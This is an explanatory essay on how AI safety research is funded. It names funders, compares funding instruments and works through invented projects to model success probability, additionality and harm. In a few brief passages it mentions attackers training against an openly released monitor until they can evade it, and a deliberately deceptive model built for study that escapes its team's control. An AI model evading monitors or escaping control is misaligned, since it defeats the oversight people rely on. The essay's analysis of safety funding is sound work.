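# Funding AI safety research when project risk is uncertain or hidden

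## Who funds AI safety research and what they cannot see

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, and how to find out when they do not. Much of it is technical. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* includes independent testing of models, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) and research into interpreting, aligning and controlling models. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body and one of the funders described below, defines alignment research in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as the part that asks how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight.

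AI companies, governments, charitable foundations and private investors all fund AI safety research. The companies do much of theirs in-house. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that they invest "substantial resources" in model safety, but gives no figure. He co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. AI companies also fund outside researchers. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies to set up the AI Safety Fund with over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

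Governments and foundations fund outside researchers, whose work they can't inspect as easily as a company manager can inspect an internal project. They have to rely on proposals from applicants who know the work better than they do and choose what to disclose. The applicants may know that an idea is a long shot, or they may be as uncertain as the funder. In both cases, the funder has to pay before anyone learns whether the idea works, and much more money is available in 2026 than before.

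### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the UK AI Security Institute's main fund for outside alignment research. According to the timetable in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, it opened on 30 July 2025 and took applications until 10 September. The fund started with over £15 million and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute scored each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. It then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board read the full proposals. In February 2026 it announced 60 awards. The projects come from eight countries, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

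About one in thirteen applicants received funding. Roughly seven in eight were rejected at the shortlisting stage, for which the published timetable allowed one week. Of the 101 shortlisted teams, 60 won a grant.

By then, new partners had brought the fund to £27 million. In February the AI Security Institute described that sum as available, but its later page, *The Alignment Project*, describes it as already awarded, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. If the later page is right, the average grant was about £450,000.

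The institute lists sixteen backers, including itself. The public ones are UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia. Canada is contributing up to $1 million through CIFAR, a research organisation that is also on the list. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The rest are philanthropies and private funds: Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

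OpenAI put in £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The money helps pay for research into the dangers of OpenAI's own products, but the company has disclaimed any say in which projects are chosen. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes its statement that the money does not "influence the existing process". Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private funders offered to invest in alignment work that could become a business.

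The awards cover a wide range. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose results should be easier to predict than those of today's methods. They plan to find out whether this holds at a meaningful scale. It may not, and such uncertainty is normal in this research.

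When the AI Security Institute announced the awards, it said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. Applications are closed, and the institute now says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The AI Security Institute has also run smaller schemes. *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that one awarded 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 from over 300 applications. Another, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 for grants of £50,000 to £200,000. In *Grants*, which sets out the fund's terms, the institute asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Economists call this additionality. It is awkward to ask applicants to certify it, because they are the ones who know whether another funder is about to approve the work.

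### The foundations

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is much larger. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. That grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to start new organisations through *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders.

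The OpenAI Foundation's spending on safety research is harder to estimate, because its headline figures also cover much other work. On 24 March 2026 (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*), it promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Taylor, who chairs its board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that this would go to life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. AI resilience is the closest of these to safety research, and Zaremba reported that the foundation was finalising over $130 million in grants for it. Those grants cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and model safety, and he does not say how much goes to each.

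The OpenAI Foundation could pay for far more. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it made about $41 million in grants that year. In December 2026, the Chinese trade outlet TMTPost reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars of that.

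The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, works on a smaller scale. It estimated that its 2026 rounds would give away $20 million to $40 million in total, with recommendations due through the autumn. It expected $10 million to $20 million of that to go through its main track, where six recommenders review the applications, according to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Some of the total will go to causes other than AI. In 2025 the fund allocated $34.33 million, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

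The figures for other donors are rougher. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at $60 million in 2025 and $350 million in 2026. The compiler got the second number by doubling the growth that Longview's website showed between the end of 2025 and June. Much of the money that donors hope to give in future depends on the value of AI companies, as Stan (2026) explains in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

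### Who bears the loss and who gains

Most of the money above is in grants. Other ways to fund research differ in who loses money when a project fails and who profits when it works. Suppose a team needs £500,000 to build a tool that will bring in £2 million if it works. The interest rate, the share and the size of the prize below are made up for the comparison.

| Instrument | Who pays at the start | If the project fails | If it succeeds |
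|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Funder | Funder loses £500,000 | Team keeps all £2 million |
| Success-repaid loan at 50% interest | Funder | Funder forgives the loan and loses £500,000 | Team repays £750,000 and keeps £1.25 million |
| Equity, for a 40% share | Investor | Investor loses £500,000 | Investor receives £800,000 and the team £1.2 million |
| Prize of £1 million | Team | Team loses £500,000 | Team keeps £2 million and the funder pays it £1 million more |

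A success-repaid loan is a loan that the team repays with interest if the project succeeds and that the funder forgives if it fails. With a bank loan, the borrower still owes the money after a failure. A success-repaid loan closely resembles equity, where an investor buys part of the business, but a shareholder gains more when a project does unexpectedly well. If the tool brought in £10 million, the lender would still get £750,000, while the shareholder would get £4 million.

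A prize turns the grant around. The team spends its own money first, and the funder pays only on seeing the result. This protects the funder completely against failure. It also shuts out any team that does not have £500,000 to lose, which must include a good many academics. (A prize is one kind of success payment: money that a team receives only if it achieves a stated result.)

Real grants are often slightly less generous than the one in the table. The Challenge Fund pays monthly in arrears, based on milestone reports, so a team must cover some costs up front and the AI Security Institute can notice if a project stalls. But a team that does the work it promised and finds nothing doesn't have to repay the money.

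The table leaves out people who never bought the tool. If the tool makes AI systems safer for them, they benefit under all four arrangements without paying. A government or a foundation counts that benefit as a success in its own right, unlike an investor who only wants a return.

### What the funder would like to know

Four quantities describe a project well enough to reason about whether to fund it.

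The success probability, *p*, is the chance that a project achieves its stated result if the team does the work properly. For the Stanford project, *p* would be the chance that the optimiser is as predictable at scale as its designers hope, if they run the tests they proposed.

The private return, *R*, is what a successful project earns its owner divided by what the project cost. A tool that costs £500,000 and brings in £2 million has *R* = 4.

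The external benefit, σ (sigma), is a successful project's value to everyone else, in the same units. If that tool also spares the public £2 million of harm, σ = 4.

The cost of funds, 1 + λ (lambda), is what one unit of the funder's money would be worth in its next best use. With λ = 0.5, a grant of £500,000 uses money that could have done £750,000 worth of good elsewhere. For a foundation, the next best use is the other grants it could have made. A government also has to add the harm done by taxation, because taxes discourage some of the work and trade they fall on.

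A funder can learn something about *R* by asking who would buy the result, and about σ by asking who would be safer because of it, though the second answer is often little better than a guess. To estimate *p*, the funder relies heavily on the applicants, who know which early experiments failed and what their colleagues say about the idea in private. Funders also decide quickly. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute, and a typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The foundation moves fast mainly because advanced AI may arrive soon, but 12 days allows little more than a check of a person's record. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that few people are available to do even that checking, though it is a recruitment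 post from Coefficient Giving's AI teams, which have good reason to stress the shortage.

Two problems arise when applicants know more than the funder. One is adverse selection, in which the terms of an offer attract the wrong applicants before anyone signs. For example, if a loan is repaid only if the project succeeds, a high interest rate will deter a team that is nearly certain to succeed, and so to repay, but not a team that privately expects to fail.

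Moral hazard arises after a grant is awarded, when a team can do less than it promised because the funder cannot observe its effort. A laboratory might win a grant on the reputation of its best researcher and then give the project to a first-year student. If the project fails, the final report will read much like one from a laboratory that worked hard and was unlucky.

### Four invented projects

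The four hypothetical projects below illustrate how these quantities work. Each costs £500,000, which is near the average Alignment Project grant, and λ is 0.5 throughout. The numbers are invented, and are not estimates of which kinds of safety research are likely to work.

Project A is an evaluation tool that AI companies would buy to test their models before release. Project B is a monitoring tool for openly released models, which anyone can download and run. Project C is a theoretical result that its researchers would publish without earning anything from it. Project D is an attempt at a commercial safety tool that is unlikely to succeed.

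| Project | *R* | *p* | σ | Owner earns on success | Others gain on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: evaluation tool | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | £2 million | £2 million |
| B: monitoring tool | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | £2 million | £2 million |
| C: theoretical result | 0 | 0.2 | 10 | Nothing | £5 million |
| D: long shot | 4 | 0.1 | 4 | £2 million | £2 million |

A, B and D have the same cost, private return and external benefit. They differ only in *p*, the number a funder is least able to check. If the three teams wrote equally confident proposals, a funder could fund D believing it to be A, and would probably learn little from the outcome. D fails nine times in ten, but A fails half the time, so one failure is only weak evidence that the project was D.

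## Which safety projects markets would leave unfunded

Of the four invented projects, a private investor would fund only A. D isn't worth funding, because it costs £500,000 and its expected value to everyone, including its owner, is only £400,000. But the expected value of B is £800,000 and that of C is £1 million, both more than the £750,000 full cost to the funder of a £500,000 grant. The case for spending public or charitable money on safety research rests on projects like B and C.

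### The public-good argument

Economists have a standard argument for subsidising research. For AI safety it goes like this:

1. The results of safety research benefit competitors and the public, as well as whoever paid for the work.
2. Whoever paid for the work captures only part of that value.
3. Therefore some research that is worth its cost never happens.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, shows how the results of safety research spread. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes how the method began as a safety technique and turned out to make models more helpful too. The paper introducing it came out in 2017, and any company could read it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that AI companies have since refined the method extensively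 and that it remains central to their leading systems. Almost everything that safety research produces is intangible, and Trout adds that economists find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other kinds.

A company looking for a new safety technique has to pay for the whole search without knowing whether it will succeed. Its competitors can then use any result without having paid for the failures, and they may also share the benefit to the company's reputation. Trout points to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Each set off a backlash against the country's whole nuclear industry, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. If AI works the same way, a company that prevents a disaster also saves its competitors from the backlash. This is only an analogy, since no AI accident has yet had effects on that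 scale.

Liability law makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company has £10 billion in assets and runs a 1% risk of causing £100 billion of harm. Research that removed the risk would prevent £1 billion of harm on average, but would save the company only £100 million in damages.

Competitors may still all want the research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls research on managing AI's risks "often an area of mutual interest" between companies and countries that otherwise compete, with an exception for sensitive intellectual property. But if everyone wants the result, everyone also has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for it. Companies can get round this by pooling their money, as four did on a small scale in the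 AI Safety Fund.

The argument holds up fairly well so far, but its conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. If project A succeeds, other people gain £2 million and its owner gains another £2 million. The owner goes ahead because their share is enough to justify the cost. Most research has spillovers of some kind, but they stop a project only when the producer's share of the value is too small to cover the cost. For a good deal of safety research, that share is large.

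### What companies gain from safety work

Delaney and colleagues considered three reasons for an AI company to do safety research: it can protect the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, and make its products more useful. Training on human feedback helps with all three, because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult a user or explain how to commit a crime. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a system working on inputs unlike its training data, could let a company sell AI for surgical robots and driverless cars.

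Trout makes a similar point about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Hallucinations probably discourage banks from using the models in their core business, so a company that eliminated them would have a large advantage over its rivals. He expects competition to lead companies to fund a lot of safety work like this, on accidents that are frequent and that customers notice.

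He does not expect markets to pay for work on rare catastrophes. A customer can see that a model makes fewer mistakes, but can't easily see that it has become less likely to cause a disaster that has never happened. The benefit may also come too late for a start-up that has to show its investors fast growth.

Trout's evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risk is suggestive but not strong. He cites press reports from 2024 and 2025 about companies that rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. He also cites OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had pledged a fifth of the compute it had then secured to that problem (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). But one of the team's two leaders went to Anthropic to continue related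 work, so some of the research may have moved elsewhere. Finally, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey measured opinions, and companies may spend more or less on safety than the experts suppose.

Trout also has an interest in the question. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, and his article proposes making insurance against AI catastrophes compulsory. He says the company did not pay for the research.

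Safety research inside an AI company needs chips as well as researchers. Gan models a laboratory in which safety research, capability research and paying customers all compete for the same chips. The model assumes that 50% of compute initially goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. These shares are not measurements, but the competition for chips is real. Anthropic has stated that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. A safety experiment there has to be worth more to the company than any other use of the same chips.

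### Important work that needs no grant

A and B would each bring other people £2 million if successful, but only B needs a grant to go ahead. Funders often begin by asking how important a problem is, which doesn't reveal this difference.

Additionality is the extent to which funding causes valuable work that nobody would otherwise have done. A grant is redundant if the work would have gone ahead in the same way without it, however important the work is. A grant for a study that nobody needs has no additionality either, even if the study would only happen with that grant, because the study has no value.

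A grant can be partly additional even if the project would have happened without it, because the project might not have happened in the same way. For example, a team with a little money of its own might build a rough version of its tool without a grant and a good version with one.

Lach, Neeman and Schankerman (2021), in *Government Financing of R&D*, build a mathematical model of government loans to start-ups around these two ideas. They conclude that a government should "target the middle". Private investors will pay for the projects most likely to succeed, and the least likely ones are not worth their cost to anyone, so public money does the most good on the projects in between. They also warn against judging a scheme on additionality or redundancy alone. A funder that refused every project that might attract private money would make no redundant grants, but it would probably turn away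 good projects that then never happened.

Applicants have an incentive to say that their work would not happen without a grant. A funder can check this claim by working out whether an investor would have paid for the work.

### The private funding test

Suppose an investor offers to back a project in return for a share of its revenue. Investors bring advice and contacts as well as money, and these raise the probability of success from *p* to β*p* (capped at 1). With β = 1.1, an investor's help raises a 50% chance of success to 55%.

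Measure everything as a multiple of the project's cost, so that the cost is 1. The project brings in *R* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Its expected revenue is therefore β*pR*, and the project is worth doing privately if that covers the cost:

β*pR* ≥ 1, or equivalently *p* ≥ 1/(β*R*)

The team's expected profit is the same however much of the cost the investor pays. Suppose project A's team has £100,000 and the investor puts up the other £400,000. Expected revenue is 1.1 × 0.5 × £2 million = £1.1 million. Competition between investors pushes the investor's share of revenue down to about 36%, which just covers the £400,000 on average. The team expects to keep the other £700,000, leaving a profit of £600,000 after subtracting its own £100,000. This equals the expected revenue minus the full cost of the project. If the team had put in £200,000, the investor would have taken a smaller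 share and the team's expected profit would still have been £600,000.

| Project | β × *p* × *R* | Expected revenue | Would an investor pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: evaluation tool | 1.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 2.2 | £1.1 million | Yes |
| B: monitoring tool | 1.1 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.88 | £440,000 | No |
| C: theoretical result | 1.1 × 0.2 × 0 = 0 | Nothing | Never |
| D: long shot | 1.1 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.44 | £220,000 | No |

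When *R* is 4, a project needs a success probability of at least 23% to pass the test. B falls just short, and a better investor would not necessarily change that. Lach and colleagues use β = 1.12 as their main estimate and also try 1.24, but even at 1.24 B still fails, with a value of 0.99. C fails at any success probability because it would earn nothing even if it succeeded.

The test does not include the external benefit σ, so B would fail it by the same £60,000 even if it saved the public £200 million.

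Lach and colleagues modelled commercial start-ups and assumed that a successful project always earns more than it cost. Applying their test to AI safety projects is an inference, and applying it to C goes a step further because C has no revenue. The model also makes favourable assumptions about investors, namely that they know *p* and are content to break even on average. An investor who paid the whole cost and wanted a 20% return would need β*pR* to reach 1.2. That would not affect A. But investors who could not tell A from D might refuse both, and then a grant to A would be additional after all.

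When an AI company does the research itself, the private return *R* includes not only sales but also fewer lawsuits, an easier time with regulators and more trust from customers. A project that earns an independent academic nothing may be worth millions to a company with a product to protect. An outside funder usually can't observe those gains, but it can look at what companies choose to work on.

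### What AI companies publish

In 2024 Delaney and colleagues collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, read the titles and abstracts, and put each of the 80 papers they found into one category.

| Area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving training on human feedback | 31 |
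| Interpretability: working out what goes on inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous properties | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI that would be safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms: models with a deliberate flaw, built for study | 1 |
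| Safety of many AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control: limiting the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 |

Four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Given companies' incentives, Delaney and colleagues expected gaps to last in safety by design, model organisms and the safety of interacting systems. Safety by design would take years to bring benefits, and could mean giving up the methods that make today's models work. A company that builds a model organism, such as a deceptive model, to study it may produce evidence that regulators or a court could use against the company. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, fault may be hard to assign, so no single company has much reason to prevent it.

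The counts are rough, and a zero can mean that the search missed relevant work. DeepMind, for example, had published work on interacting systems that did not meet the criteria. A gap in company research also doesn't show that an area lacks funding. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had already put £59 million into a programme on safety by design, so a funder who read only the table would have thought the area more neglected than it was. The Alignment Project has since funded LawZero's self-checking system.

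In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which covers research up to March 2025, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) with six American universities. They used a language model to help sort 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies still concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. The universities did most of the work on bias.

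Strauss and colleagues also searched the 9,439 generative AI papers in their collection for problems that appear once people use a model, such as misinformation, persuasion and medical errors. Only about 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these. They counted 8 company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation, although the universities had published only a little over twice as many papers overall. They found no papers from either group on addiction to AI systems or the relationships people form with them. They searched for keywords in titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some relevant papers.

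Trout thinks that companies neglect catastrophes, while Strauss and colleagues partly blame a preoccupation with catastrophes for the lack of research on everyday harm. Both could be right about what is missing. The companies' papers cluster around the model that is about to go on sale. Foundational work that might take ten years to produce results won't be ready in time to help with that model, and its effects on users can't be studied until after its release. Both kinds of neglected work can also reveal problems with the company's own products. If this reading is correct, funders should look for safety research that would take years to produce results or whose results companies might not welcome.

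Money may not be enough to support good research on harms after release. Only 6% of the universities' papers were on this subject, barely more than the companies' 4%. Strauss and colleagues argue that outsiders can't study these harms properly because the companies hold the records of what users asked and how the models replied. A grant to a researcher without those records may pay for a weak study, however neglected the subject is.

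Companies support some research that they can't keep to themselves. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists research awards and university centres among the ways the company supports academic work on alignment. OpenAI's and Amazon's contributions to the Alignment Project are more recent examples. Under the simplest public-good argument, companies would contribute nothing. But they also recruit from universities and care about their reputation, and a grant to outsiders is a fairly cheap way to help with both.

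### Safety that somebody will buy

Safety work needs customers to attract investors, and it has found some in insurance. Trout lists several start-ups that insure businesses against failures of AI products, including Armilla AI, Testudo and his own employer. Large insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb have also entered the market. An insurer gains from knowing which systems are likely to fail, and customers can treat its approval as a sign of a product's quality. Trout therefore sees little reason for governments to intervene in this part of the market. So far, though, the policies cover only small and medium-sized accidents. He also does not expect insurers to pay for speculative new ways of building AI, as long as these have no bearing on the products they insure.

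China gives some idea of what happens to safety research when there is little philanthropic money for it. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that independent AI safety work there has "basically no money", although China has 539 billionaires. It attributes the shortage mainly to the law. The Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Another law from the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the security authorities. Over the following years, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home. Domestic donors prefer established causes such as health and education, which received 62% of donations in 2023.

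ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. That estimate already looks low, because Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

In China the state does most of what philanthropy might have done. The largest institutions that work on AI safety are government bodies or have government backing, and none of them works mainly on safety. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest. It accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety, but it also builds its own language models. According to ChinaTalk, the state-backed work is valuable, but China has few jobs like those at small Western nonprofits, where a young researcher can spend years on an idea that neither the government nor an AI company considers important.

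Some Chinese companies now offer "safety-as-a-service" and have to find work that customers will pay for. By the private funding test, they can take on projects like A, but not C, which would produce nothing they could sell. This is an inference from the test, and China differs from Western countries in too many ways to blame the missing philanthropy alone. Even so, ChinaTalk describes talented people who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time but had nobody to pay them for work without a customer.

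### Work that a company would do later or keep secret

Much safety research fits neither of the test's two categories, projects that would happen and projects that would not, because a company would do the work in a few years, or would do it now and keep it secret.

If a grant only brings work forward, its value is the benefit of having that work sooner. Suppose project A's tool would prevent £400,000 of harm to the public each year for five years, until new models make it useless. The total is £2 million, as in the original example. If an AI company would otherwise build the same tool two years later, the grant adds only the first two years of benefit, or £800,000. With a 50% chance of success, the grant's expected benefit to the public is £400,000. A funder who ignored the company's plans would estimate it at £1 million.

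Two years could still matter a great deal if dangerous models arrive in the meantime. Early outside work may also persuade companies to join in. Delaney and colleagues expected AI companies to take up control research if outsiders showed it was promising. The first grants in such an area can fund work that mostly wouldn't have happened without them, while later grants for the same work can be redundant.

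Secrecy is harder to allow for, because an outside funder can't tell whether a company has left a problem alone or solved it privately. Strauss and colleagues found signs that AI companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. Delaney and colleagues suspect that robustness research is especially likely to stay private, since a paper on how to stop an attack can help the attacker. Some safety research also makes models more capable, which is another reason to hide it from competitors. Sometimes work also goes unpublished because the researchers don't want to write it up.

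A secret result can make one company's models safer, but it does nothing for anyone else's. A funder who pays outsiders to repeat the research and publish it therefore gives everyone else a result they didn't have. If the company hasn't published only because writing up the result takes effort, it would be much cheaper to pay for the write-up. Paying for publication could do harm, though, if the company kept the result secret because it is dangerous.

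Independent safety evaluations are worth funding when a company would otherwise evaluate its own models. AI companies have good reasons to develop safety evaluations, but also a reason to make them easy to pass. Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't fully solve this, because a company can choose the evaluator with the easier tests. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should consider supporting work on evaluations regardless of how much the companies spend on it. They argue that an independent test of a model is a different product from the company's own test, so paying for both is not redundant.

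None of this helps if the grant replaces money the company had already set aside. The company can then spend the saved cash (or compute, in Gan's terms) on whatever it likes, including making its models more capable.

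## Unknown risk, hidden risk and the risk of harm

A funder who turns down a safety project as too risky could mean any of three things. In the case of project B, the hypothetical monitoring tool for openly released models, perhaps nobody has tried such a tool on models that users can modify, so nobody has a good idea whether it will work. The team may instead have tried it, found that it missed most misuse, and left that out of the proposal. Or the tool may work, and attackers may download it and practise with it until they can evade any monitor of that kind.

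Unknown risk and hidden risk both concern a project's probability of success, *p*, and a funder can reduce them by learning more. The risk of harm concerns the damage a successful project could do, so a better estimate of *p* doesn't reduce it.

### Who knows the success probability

The funder and the applicant may each have a good estimate of *p* or a poor one, which gives four cases.

| Who has a good estimate of *p* | Example | Fitting response |
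|---|---|---|
| Both | A team wants to run an established safety test on newly released models, and earlier runs nearly always worked | Compare the expected benefit with the cost, and pay with a plain grant |
| Neither | A team has a new training method that nobody has tried on a large model | Use the average estimate, and consider a small first grant to learn more |
| Applicant only | A team's pilot study failed, and the proposal leaves it out | Ask for failed results, or offer terms that only a confident team would accept |
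| Funder only | Three earlier grantees tried the same idea and reported privately that it failed | Tell the applicant as much as confidentiality allows |

A funder that reads hundreds of proposals and gets reports from past grantees can easily know about unpublished failures that a new team hasn't heard of. If the funder tells the team about them, the team can change its plan or drop it, but if the funder only sends a rejection, the team may take the same idea to another funder.

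Funders often find it hard to tell whether an applicant is hiding a project's risk or doesn't know it. An honest team with a new idea will give a vague answer about its chances of success, and so will a team hiding a failed pilot. A funder who assumes the worst will impose tough terms on honest applicants too.

### Acting on the average

When neither side knows more than the other, a risk-neutral funder can act on its average estimate of *p*. Such a funder values a one-in-ten chance of £10 million of benefit the same as a certain £1 million, which is reasonable when each grant is a small part of the budget.

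B has a 20% chance of being worth £4 million, so its expected value is £800,000. Now suppose that this chance, *p*, is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, and nobody can tell which. The expected value is £200,000 in one case and £1.4 million in the other, and the average is still £800,000. The uncertainty about *p* doesn't change the expected value of B, because expected value is proportional to *p*.

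This is why a low *p* is no reason to refuse a grant. Delaney and colleagues point out that research success is hard to predict, and think funders should often back "moonshots" that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. Project C, the theoretical result, is a small moonshot.

The shortcut works only if *p* and the value of success are unrelated. A monitoring tool may be most likely to work on weak models, where it is least useful. Suppose it has a 35% chance of working if models stay weak, when success would be worth £2 million, and a 5% chance if they become dangerous, when success would be worth £6 million. If the two futures are equally likely, the averages are still 20% and £4 million, and multiplying them gives £800,000. But the expected value is £700,000 in the first future and £300,000 in the second, so the correct average is £500,000, which is less than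 the £750,000 cost of the funder's money.

### When experts disagree about the average

An average is only useful if people can agree on it. Suppose one reviewer of B's proposal puts *p* at 0.3 and another puts it at 0.1. B is worth £1.2 million on the first estimate, so the funder should pay, but only £400,000 on the second, so the funder should refuse. Weighting the two equally gives an average of 0.2, just above the 0.1875 at which B breaks even. But if the funder trusts the second reviewer slightly more and gives that estimate 60% of the weight, the average drops to 0.18 and B loses its grant. The decision depends on the weights, and usually nobody has any evidence for them.

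The funder should first find out why the reviewers disagree. The more optimistic reviewer may have seen unpublished results and could describe them. Or the two may disagree about whether findings on small models carry over to large ones, which an experiment could test before the funder commits the full sum.

If the sceptic and the optimist still disagree, the funder can compare how bad each mistake would be. Funding B wastes £350,000 if the sceptic is right, while refusing it gives up £450,000 if the optimist is right, so a funder that wants to keep its worst possible mistake small would fund B. Gan uses this rule, known as minimax regret, for a regulator who must set how an AI company divides its compute before anyone knows how well safety research works.

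The rule avoids weights, but it gives a lot of power to whoever holds the most extreme opinion. If a third reviewer put *p* at 0.05, funding B could waste £550,000, so a funder following the rule would refuse. Someone still has to decide which opinions are worth including.

### Contracts can't reveal what nobody knows

Some funding terms lead applicants to reveal what they know. A funder could offer every team a choice between £550,000 outright and £500,000 plus another £200,000 if the project succeeds. The team behind project A, with *p* = 0.5, would expect £600,000 from the second offer and take it. The team behind the long shot D, with *p* = 0.1, would expect only £520,000 from the second offer and take the first. The funder could then tell the two projects apart without asking either team for its odds.

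If the teams know no more about their projects than the funder does, each thinks it is equally likely to have a project like A or one like D. Each therefore puts *p* at 0.3 and expects £560,000 from the second offer. Both accept it, so the funder learns nothing from their choices.

The terms can still do harm. A team that takes the second offer gives up a certain £50,000 for a payment that depends on an outcome it can't predict, and a small nonprofit may not be able to afford that. It might turn down both offers, or take the first out of caution and appear to be hiding a risk. Payment for success can have other uses, such as encouraging effort, but it can't reveal information that the applicant doesn't have.

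### When success does harm

So far σ, the external benefit of a successful project, has been positive. It doesn't have to be. The same result can make AI systems safer and help companies build more powerful ones sooner, so it is better to split σ into two parts:

σ = *g* − *h*

Here *g* is the safety gained and *h* is the harm done by advancing capability, both as multiples of the project's cost. If *h* is larger than *g*, σ is negative and other people would be better off if the project failed.

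Project E would develop a cheaper way to train models on human feedback. Its team has done similar work before and will almost certainly succeed. Like the researchers behind C, the team would publish the method and earn nothing from it. As before, a £500,000 grant has a full cost of £750,000.

| | C: theoretical result | E: cheaper training method |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Safety gained on success | £5 million | £1.5 million |
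| Harm on success | None | £2.5 million |
| Expected external benefit | £1 million | −£900,000 |
| After the full cost of the grant | £250,000 | −£1.65 million |

E is a much worse project to fund, even though it is more than four times as likely to succeed and would do less damage in the hands of a bad team. With *p* = 0.1, the loss would be £850,000, most of which is the cost of the grant. Even if the harm were only £1 million, E's expected benefit would be £450,000, which is less than the grant costs. Yet E would score well on feasibility, one of the AI Security Institute's criteria.

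A failed project can do harm too, for example if a team builds a deceptive model to study it and then loses control of it. Since *p* doesn't include this harm, the funder has to subtract it separately.

Delaney and colleagues say that funders should be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good, but also that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research. Funders can therefore disagree about *h*, and the most optimistic funder may then fund the project alone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

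### What safety benchmarks measure

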